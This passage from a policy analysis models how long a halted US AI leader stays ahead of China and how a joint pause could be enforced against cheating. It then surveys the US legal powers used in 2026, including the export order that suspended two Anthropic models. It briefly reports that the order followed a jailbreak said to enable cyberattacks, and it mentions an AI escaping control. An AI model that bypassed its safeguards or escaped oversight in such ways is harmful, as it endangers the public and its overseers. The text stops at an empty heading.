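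The follower in Gan's model makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds capability at a speed *a*. Diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader, closes a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. Its total speed is therefore *a* + *δG*. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

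A six-month lead means the follower would need six months to cover the gap at its current speed. It can't keep up that speed against a halted leader, because the closer it gets, the less it has left to learn from the leader, until it has only its own research to rely on. A halted leader therefore stays ahead longer than its raw lead, by a factor of (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If *u* is about 3.9, diffusion supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt. The factor is then 2, and a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. If *u* is 1, diffusion supplies half, and the same lead lasts 8.3 months. The table shows both cases month by month, with the follower's original speed set to 1 and the gap measured in months of progress at that speed.

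| Months after the halt | Gap left, *u* = 3.9 | Follower's speed, *u* = 3.9 | Gap left, *u* = 1 | Follower's speed, *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | None | 0.50 |
| 12 | None | 0.20 | None | 0.50 |

Suppose American companies stopped for good and China was the only follower. In the case where China depends more on American models, the world's best AI would stand still for about 12 months and then advance at a fifth of its old speed. In the other case, it would stand still for about eight months and then advance at half its old speed. In both cases, progress would gradually speed up as China added compute. China's dependence therefore has a modest effect on when it would catch up and a larger one on how fast AI would advance afterward.

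### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if its speed, *v*, is at least the speed of the follower's own research, *a*. The gap moves toward (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. When *v* is below *a*, that number is negative, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches the finish first.

In the 12-month example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow down by nearly 80% and stay in first place. But it would lose most of its lead. Even at half speed, its lead would shrink from six months of progress toward about two. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. A long slowdown therefore uses up time that the leader might want for a pause later, when AI is more dangerous.

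In a fuller version of Gan's model, compute keeps growing and AI speeds up AI research. This version covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The leader normally spends half its compute on making models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead, partly because the model assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. If the leader cut the share to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

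This room to slow down depends on the follower having much less compute. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader. It would need less than six months because the leader did the same work earlier, with fewer chips than the follower would have now. Chip controls therefore matter to a unilateral slowdown even if Chinese developers currently owe most of their progress to American models.

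Policies that weaken the follower would lengthen the 12 months somewhat. In the fuller version, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Gan does not estimate what either would cost or whether a government could do it.

### Where the 12 months comes from

Gan took both the size of the lead and the 12-month catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The forecasters put the raw American lead at four to eight months. They reasoned that China gets much of its progress by distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so it would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted. They showed no calculation for the one-year estimate and had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals as a whole.

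Gan then worked backward to the share of Chinese progress that would make these numbers consistent. The resulting 80% follows from the forecasters' belief that China depends heavily on American work, so it isn't evidence for that belief. Gan acknowledges this, calling the share "model-implied rather than directly measured".

The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion also depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a four-month lead implies a share of 94%, while an eight-month lead implies 58%. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag in April would favor the lower figure. If diffusion supplies half of the progress, the catch-up time is about five and a half months for a four-month lead and about 11 months for an eight-month lead.

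Compute estimates give a rough check on the other part of the model, the follower's own research. In the fuller version, the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, which looks low. *Why America Wins*, an earlier essay from the AI Futures Project, put OpenAI at 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek at barely 1%. By Gan's rule, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should do research about a third as fast. His results for followers near that level give catch-up times between 7.6 and 9.1 months. The compute figures are old and approximate, and Chinese developers have weaker chips and software. Even so, a 12-month catch-up time seems more likely to be too long than too short.

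The follower in the model also keeps to a fixed plan whatever the leader does. Beijing might respond to an American halt by putting more compute into a single project. That could speed up China's progress, which the AI Futures Project argues depends on how much compute one project can use. But if Chinese policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about AGI, as Chan argues, they might not take the opportunity. American companies might also buy fewer chips during a halt, whereas compute in the model keeps growing at the same rate.

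Losing the lead for a while would not necessarily be disastrous either. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts with far more compute and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something decisive, such as disabling the other country's weapons. But this result relies on the same low estimate of the follower's own research.

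The AI Futures Project gives other reasons to slow down without China. China might do the same, and American officials would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. If Chinese dominance became imminent, American companies could speed up again. The group also thinks American companies are so vulnerable to spies that, if they race, China might steal the most dangerous models soon after they are built. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead. The group estimates that a domestic slowdown could provide "at most a year or so" of extra time.

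That year would have to begin at the right time. The forecasters are confident that the United States should slow down aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but they disagree about whether to start earlier.

### Domestic rules that could make things worse

Gan uses the fuller version to compare ways of slowing down. In it, each country's AI has some chance of causing a catastrophe every month. That chance rises with the AI's capability and rate of improvement, and falls as the country learns more about safety. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader developed alone at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. These numbers describe an alarming scenario, so only the comparisons between policies are useful.

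| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
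| Uses only older models to do AI research | 87% | 97% |

With a rival racing, the risk ceiling and the rule about older models make the world less safe than no slowdown at all, even though they reduce the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. Both slow the leader most in the last months, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world spends longer with two very powerful AIs, one of them built with much less safety research. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly.

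The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, however, consider a ceiling on risk the ideal form of regulation and want most of the slowdown to come late, when the risk is higher and smarter AI could help with safety research. That makes sense for a country without a close rival, or for two countries slowing down together, but Gan's results support an early pause or a steady limit on research for a country acting alone.

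The risk in the table depends more on which column's assumption is true than on the policy. The first column assumes that the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless, perhaps by using its own AI for defense. If it can't, an American pause barely helps, because the follower's development remains dangerous. In that case, sharing safety research would help much more. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety discoveries, the risk with a 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 47%.

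### A joint pause and its clock

A joint pause differs little from a unilateral one in the first year. If both countries stop capability research for 12 months but continue safety research, Gan puts the global risk at 27%, compared with 29% if only the leader stops. But a joint pause can last longer, while a leader pausing alone has to resume after 12 months to stay ahead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both countries go on to finish, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

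The forecasters likewise think an international agreement could delay superintelligence by years and perhaps decades. In *AI 2040*, their scenario for Plan A, the two governments delay it from 2030 to 2040, with a verified pause on frontier development for the last five years.

Data centers keep growing while research stands still, so the longer the follower waited to break the agreement, the more compute it would have and the faster it could catch up. If it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models would look the same as before, but the leader would have about half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

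Gan models the decision to cheat as a game. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would most like to advance in secret while the other waits. To deter this, inspectors must be able to uncover cheating at a rate of at least *ξ*/*w* findings a month, where *w* is the number of months in which a discovery would still come in time and *ξ* measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the main example *ξ* is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires a rate of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. A shorter window requires more spending on inspection. Below 6.9 months, inspection costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails.

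That happens after 18.9 months in the example. The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.
- If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it can last until month 25.5.
- If restarting development takes two months, it can last only until month 10.9. The result is the same if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.
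- If the follower has as much compute as the leader, no agreement can start at the original monitoring cost, though one could at half the cost.

Gan chose illustrative values for the cost of monitoring and for how much each government values survival and control, so the figure of month 18.9 is too uncertain to plan around. There is more reason to trust the general conclusion that a pause becomes harder to enforce as compute accumulates, and that limits on new chips would help prevent this. The AI Futures Project also worries that a large stock of unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response.

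Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating may still not stop a country that tries it. In the example, at the lowest inspection rate that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence works because cheating is no better a bet than cooperating, so it could fail if a government misjudged the odds.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed even when both countries would benefit from it and could afford to monitor it. If each expects the other to race, racing is still the best choice for both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rival companies. In its model, companies that see little danger never sustain a joint slowdown, and companies that see moderate danger can sustain one only if they would detect cheating quickly enough. If the danger is great enough, they can cooperate even if detection is slow.

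### What China has said and done

American and Chinese officials have both given reasons to expect a race. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank that favors testing whether China would cooperate. Six days later, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized calls for pacing, and its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said countries should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

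Chinese objections focused more on the export controls in Amodei's proposal than on the idea of a slowdown. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted its access to compute. Goldstein and Salib raised a similar problem. In the model, though, a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, so the controls that make China reluctant to sign an agreement would also make cheating easier to deter.

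Chinese interest in AI safety predates this dispute. China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and co-sponsored a United Nations resolution (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). According to ABC News, the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a faster effort to manage AI's security risks. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes sympathetic Chinese coverage of Western warnings, including a widely republished commentary on a panel where two leading Chinese academics discussed existential risk with Senator Bernie Sanders. This is evidence that Chinese officials and readers don't dismiss the danger, though it doesn't commit China to slowing down.

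The Chinese government has continued to promote faster and more open AI development. In July 2026, Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and urged governments to embrace open-source AI. Hajdari sees no sign that China wants to slow down.

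The organization could someday help China bring other countries into an agreement. At present, it gives China a way to shape AI rules without the United States. China's support for open models would also complicate a slowdown, because a developer that publishes its weights gives every other country a better starting point.

Chinese companies also appear to do less safety work. Chinese law requires government reviews of models before release, but Hajdari reports that many laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have focused on capability. This gives some support to Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety more slowly, although Hajdari's sources are unnamed industry observers.

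#### The incident hotline

The most concrete step so far is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. The two governments described it in almost identical terms, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls the AI dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

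Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, shortly before the United States and China were due to meet in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff their alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

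A hotline could help if an AI escaped control and threatened both countries, because each would have a strong reason to warn the other. But it would do little to enforce a pause, because a country secretly training a better model would not call to report it. The inspectors in Gan's game would still have to detect the training themselves. The planned exchange of testing methods might help more with enforcement, since inspectors would need an agreed way to measure what a model can do.

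### Evidence for and against slowing down alone

The case for a unilateral slowdown would be stronger if the crackdown on distillation sharply slowed Chinese progress, if China stayed at least eight months behind, or if China adopted limits on training that outsiders could verify. Better security at American companies would make a slowdown safer, because stealing a model's weights could close much of the gap at once.

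Some developments would weaken the case for slowing down alone. If a Chinese company matched an ability that no American company had released, it would probably have done so through its own research or espionage, and an American halt would not reliably stop either. The United States would have less time for a pause if China combined several companies' compute or obtained large new supplies of advanced chips. Evidence that Beijing planned to exploit an American pause would also weaken the case.

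A short halt could test how much the follower depends on diffusion, but the leader would lose much of its lead before the result was clear. After three months, the follower would be working at 67% of its original speed if diffusion had supplied 80% of its progress, and at 78% if it had supplied half. Benchmarks that disagree by months about the size of the lag could easily miss this difference. By six months the difference would be clearer, but in both cases the leader would have lost more than two thirds of its lead. A follower that needed no American help would be easier to identify, because its speed would not fall at all.

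If American companies slowed their public releases, as *America First* suggests, researchers could measure whether Chinese progress slowed. The companies would not have to give up any of their lead for this test.

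## What existing US law allows the government to order

A slowdown like the ones in Gan's model needs American companies to take part, and the government would need legal power over any that refused. Congress has never passed a law that lets officials approve or stop the training of an AI model. In 2026 officials instead used laws that Congress had written for other purposes, mainly export control and military purchasing. Those laws give the government a lot of power over who may use a finished model, but much less over how fast a company builds the next one.

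### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, that led it to switch off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The letter required a license for foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models were closely related, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only approved organizations could use Mythos 5. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That was too little time to sort its users by nationality.

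The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found one the day before, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, but also sells its own AI models.

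The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the government's account from David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House. Sacks said the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon. He also said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Rasser says it is unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's findings before the government acted.

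Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. On 30 June, his department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

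Under the order, Anthropic could still train new models, and it could use the blocked ones internally as long as no foreign employee had access to them. That condition could have slowed the company's research, because AI companies employ many foreigners, but it lasted only two weeks for Mythos 5.

The order probably also influenced other companies. On the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The White House had set up a voluntary review of new models on 2 June, and companies had now seen what could happen to a company that refused a request. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

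### The export law behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical information as well as goods, so an export can take place without a physical shipment.

The department's export bureau, BIS, usually creates a control by publishing a rule, often after asking for comments. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, and the government does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular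 Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Export controls could cover foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. The law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled designs in a San Francisco office, the employer has exported them to India. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

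Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation is about particular countries, and nobody had previously used it to require a license for a Canadian or Japanese user.

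### Three readings of what Commerce controlled

Export law applies to an identifiable item, but it was unclear what the item was in this case. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best, because sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had already treated them as a controlled item. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would have affected only the foreign employees who work with them, and Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running for everyone else. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

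This reading matters most for the pace of development. If Commerce required a license for every foreign researcher who handled a frontier model's weights, it could slow the work of any American developer without regulating training directly. This would be a clumsy method, because the delay would depend on how many foreigners a company employed, and those who left could take their skills to a competitor abroad.

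Under the second reading, Commerce controlled the model because of the information its answers might contain. The regulations define technology partly as information for developing or using other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helped a foreign user build one could therefore count as an export. But most of what Fable 5 produced was unrelated to hacking, so this reading supports a ban on all access only if the safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this. Mayer Brown also observes that the letter doesn't identify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop or use.

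*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests officials could use to decide whether to restrict a model over dangerous outputs. They could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could restrict any model that has a sensitive ability. Anthropic assumed the first test when it argued in its defense that other models could find the same flaws. The second test would cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer thinks agencies may drift toward the second because it is easier to apply, while the first would require them to know what every other model in the world can do.

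The third reading, that any access counts as an export, is the closest to the order as Anthropic described it but has the weakest legal support. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also expresses doubt that letting a foreigner use Fable amounts to "releasing" it.

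The government's position has some merit. Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology. On this view, officials who fear that a model will give foreigners cyber capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is reasonable in an emergency, but it assumes that access is an export, which is the point in doubt.

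Nationality is also hard to check online. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, notes that users can disguise their location and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing answers to a foreigner. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship. If it does, a future order could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected. That would harm the company less, so the government might be more willing to issue such an order.

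### Could a court have stopped the order?

Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a court on 23 June to strike down the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion is an American company with developers in Canada. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the harm Legion wanted the court to stop.

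Export controls are harder to challenge in court than most agency actions because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. That law usually lets people sue when an agency's action affects them and the agency lacked good reasons for it. It also requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules. Because of the exemption, a company can't win just by showing that Commerce made a poor decision, and has to show that it exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

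Legion argued that the order went beyond any statute Commerce could have relied on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court's decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 has made this argument more promising. A general power to switch off AI models would clearly be that important, and the 2018 act doesn't mention AI models.

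An AI developer could also challenge a government order on free speech grounds. In the 1990s, programmers who wanted to publish encryption code abroad argued that export licensing restricted their speech, and some judges agreed that source code is a form of expression. A developer could make the same argument about publishing model weights, and its customers might make it about a model's answers. The argument would probably be weaker against a limit on training, which restricts how a company uses its computers rather than what it publishes.

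But courts are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) adds that Amodei had made the government's case easier by arguing, in an essay that same month, that frontier models were dangerous enough for the government to need the power to block them. He also asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic said the order lacked.

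Rozenshtein considers the legal basis "facially plausible". That seems fair for a control on weights, but the legal basis for a ban on all foreign access is doubtful. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it within hours and chose to negotiate, so it is better evidence of Commerce's leverage than of its legal authority.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, as well as exports of those items. It would apply when a foreign person uses an item from a different location and the Secretary of Commerce determines that this could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. A foreign engineer in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Virginia would meet the first condition. Commerce would have to inform two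 congressional committees of planned rules but would not need their approval.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, where it remained in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists Senate passage as pending. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick went to the same committee. So when Commerce claimed the power in June, only the House had voted to create it.

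Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that current law doesn't cover remote access. It is some evidence, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence because the agency itself described the limits of its power in them.

If the bill became law, Commerce would still need to show that a model is a controlled item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this by publishing a temporary control that describes the models of concern by their technical features, so that every developer would know where the limit was. With that control and the bill, the government would have a secure legal basis for deciding which foreigners may use American models, but it still could not stop Americans from training or using them.

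BIS did not need the bill for its November rule on renting chips, because the rule works through the sale of the hardware. No comparable sale occurs when a model stays on its developer's own servers.

### Other powers Washington could use

The government has several other ways to pressure an AI company. The table shows their effects on release and sales separately from their effects on training.

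| Power | Release and sales | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | Sets terms for sales to agencies | Only if a company accepts limits to win a contract |
| "Supply chain risk" label | Ends some or all defense sales | Indirectly, if suppliers of compute had to cut ties |
| Defense Production Act | Can require sales to the government | Possibly, by redirecting compute |
| Emergency economic powers | Can block foreign transactions | Indirectly, by blocking foreign money |
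| Permits for data centers and power | No direct effect | Slowly, by limiting new capacity |

#### Federal purchasing

Like any customer, the government can choose its suppliers and negotiate conditions. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that all its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". The administration also proposed terms that would give it similar freedom with all the AI it buys, though these were not final as of late June.

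A future administration could use contracts to slow development. For example, it could buy only from companies that capped their training runs or waited between models. But a company can turn the business down. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and a single leading model can cost more than that to build. Purchasing conditions would influence a company that was undecided about slowing down, but not one that expected to earn far more by going fast.

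#### The "supply chain risk" dispute

The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model Claude led to the main court fight over government power and AI in 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, which barred using Claude to control lethal autonomous weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail. On 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei, then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop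 using its products, and Hegseth barred all defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon based the formal label, dated 3 March, on two statutes. Each statute had its own procedure for challenging the label in court, and the courts reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the first statute on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's four-page justification relied on the claim, which the government later abandoned, that Anthropic could get into its models after the military had installed them.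 Lin pointed out that a few days before the Pentagon called Anthropic a danger, the government had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. That statute defines a supply chain risk with words such as "sabotage", "manipulate" and "deny". The majority read "manipulate" as skillful control and "deny" as declining to allow, and neither meaning requires bad intent. A supplier that openly limits what its product may do can therefore count as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range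 of Activities* (2026).

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling lets the Pentagon treat ordinary license terms as a security threat. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The argument for the Pentagon is that an army can't plan operations that depend on software whose maker may object to a lawful mission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave this problem too little weight. The problem is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

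The appeals ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth's wider ban could have stopped Anthropic from training models, which losing defense sales alone would not do. Anthropic depends on rented compute, and the largest American cloud companies are also defense contractors. If they had obeyed the ban literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost the machines it trains on. No other action in 2026 came as close to giving the government control over a company's development. Lin ruled that Hegseth had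 no legal authority for the wider ban, so a future government seeking to cut off a developer's compute would need a better legal basis.

#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry could supply the armed forces. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and collect information about industry. Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years.

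President Biden used the power to collect information in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order didn't limit what anyone could train, but it would have shown officials which companies were preparing the largest models. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A later president could restore the requirement without Congress as long as the underlying power was still in force.

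In February, Hegseth threatened to use the act quite differently, to make Anthropic supply its model on the government's terms. The government's power under the act is strongest when it wants something a company already sells. It is less clear that the Pentagon could have made Anthropic drop its conditions of use or retrain Claude to behave differently. Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no court has had to decide that question.

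Of the act's powers, allocation could slow training most directly. A president could in theory order cloud companies to reserve much of their capacity for defense work, which would leave less for commercial developers. The president can control the general civilian market for a material this way only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. AI chips might qualify. But Congress wrote the act to increase production for defense, and a president who used it to leave chips idle would risk a lawsuit.

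The act could also help companies that want to slow down together. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for defense purposes and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. This would remove one of the obstacles Leicht identified, although the government would have to argue that a slowdown contributes to national defense.

#### Emergency economic powers

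The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Biden used the act in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI and chips. In January 2024 his administration also proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

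The act has two limits that matter for AI. One is the Berman Amendment, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that the amendment ruled out the June order. Congress wrote it with news and art in mind, but chatbot text could plausibly qualify too. The other limit is the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs, which makes it riskier for a president to claim new powers based on the act's general language.

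This act gives the president little power to block an American company from training a model in Texas with American money. The president could more easily use it to cut off a company's foreign investors and customers. That would make it harder for the company to pay for more compute, which might slow it down, but the effect would be smaller for companies with enough American backing.

#### Permits for data centers and power

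A data center needs land, electricity and usually backup generators, all of which can require government approval. State and local authorities make most of these decisions. The federal government controls construction on its own land and in many wetlands, and it sets the air pollution standards that state agencies apply to gas turbines and generators. So far the Trump administration has used its powers to speed up construction. In July 2025, the president told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal land available for them.

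A government that wanted to slow AI development could delay or refuse permits. It would have to give reasons that the relevant law recognizes, such as pollution, because a judge could overturn a refusal that was really about the pace of AI. Unlike export controls, environmental permits are fully subject to the Administrative Procedure Act.

Denying permits also limits only new capacity. If the government somehow blocked every new data center in the country while developers' demand for compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have 40% of the compute they wanted after one year and 16% after two. That would be a severe constraint, but the full effect would take longer because builders already have permits for many unfinished sites. Companies could also build in allied countries, unless Washington refused to license the chips. Denying permits would therefore do little to slow training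 within months, but it could prevent a buildup of compute during a long pause.

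## Licensing and the power to block training or release

Congress could give the government more power over training by passing a licensing law, which would forbid companies from training or releasing certain models without official permission. The June order worked a little like a license for foreign users of two finished models. Most 2026 proposals would do less, because they would let a company go ahead unless the government objected. The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure, since a company that needs a license has to wait for their decision.

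### How a license would work

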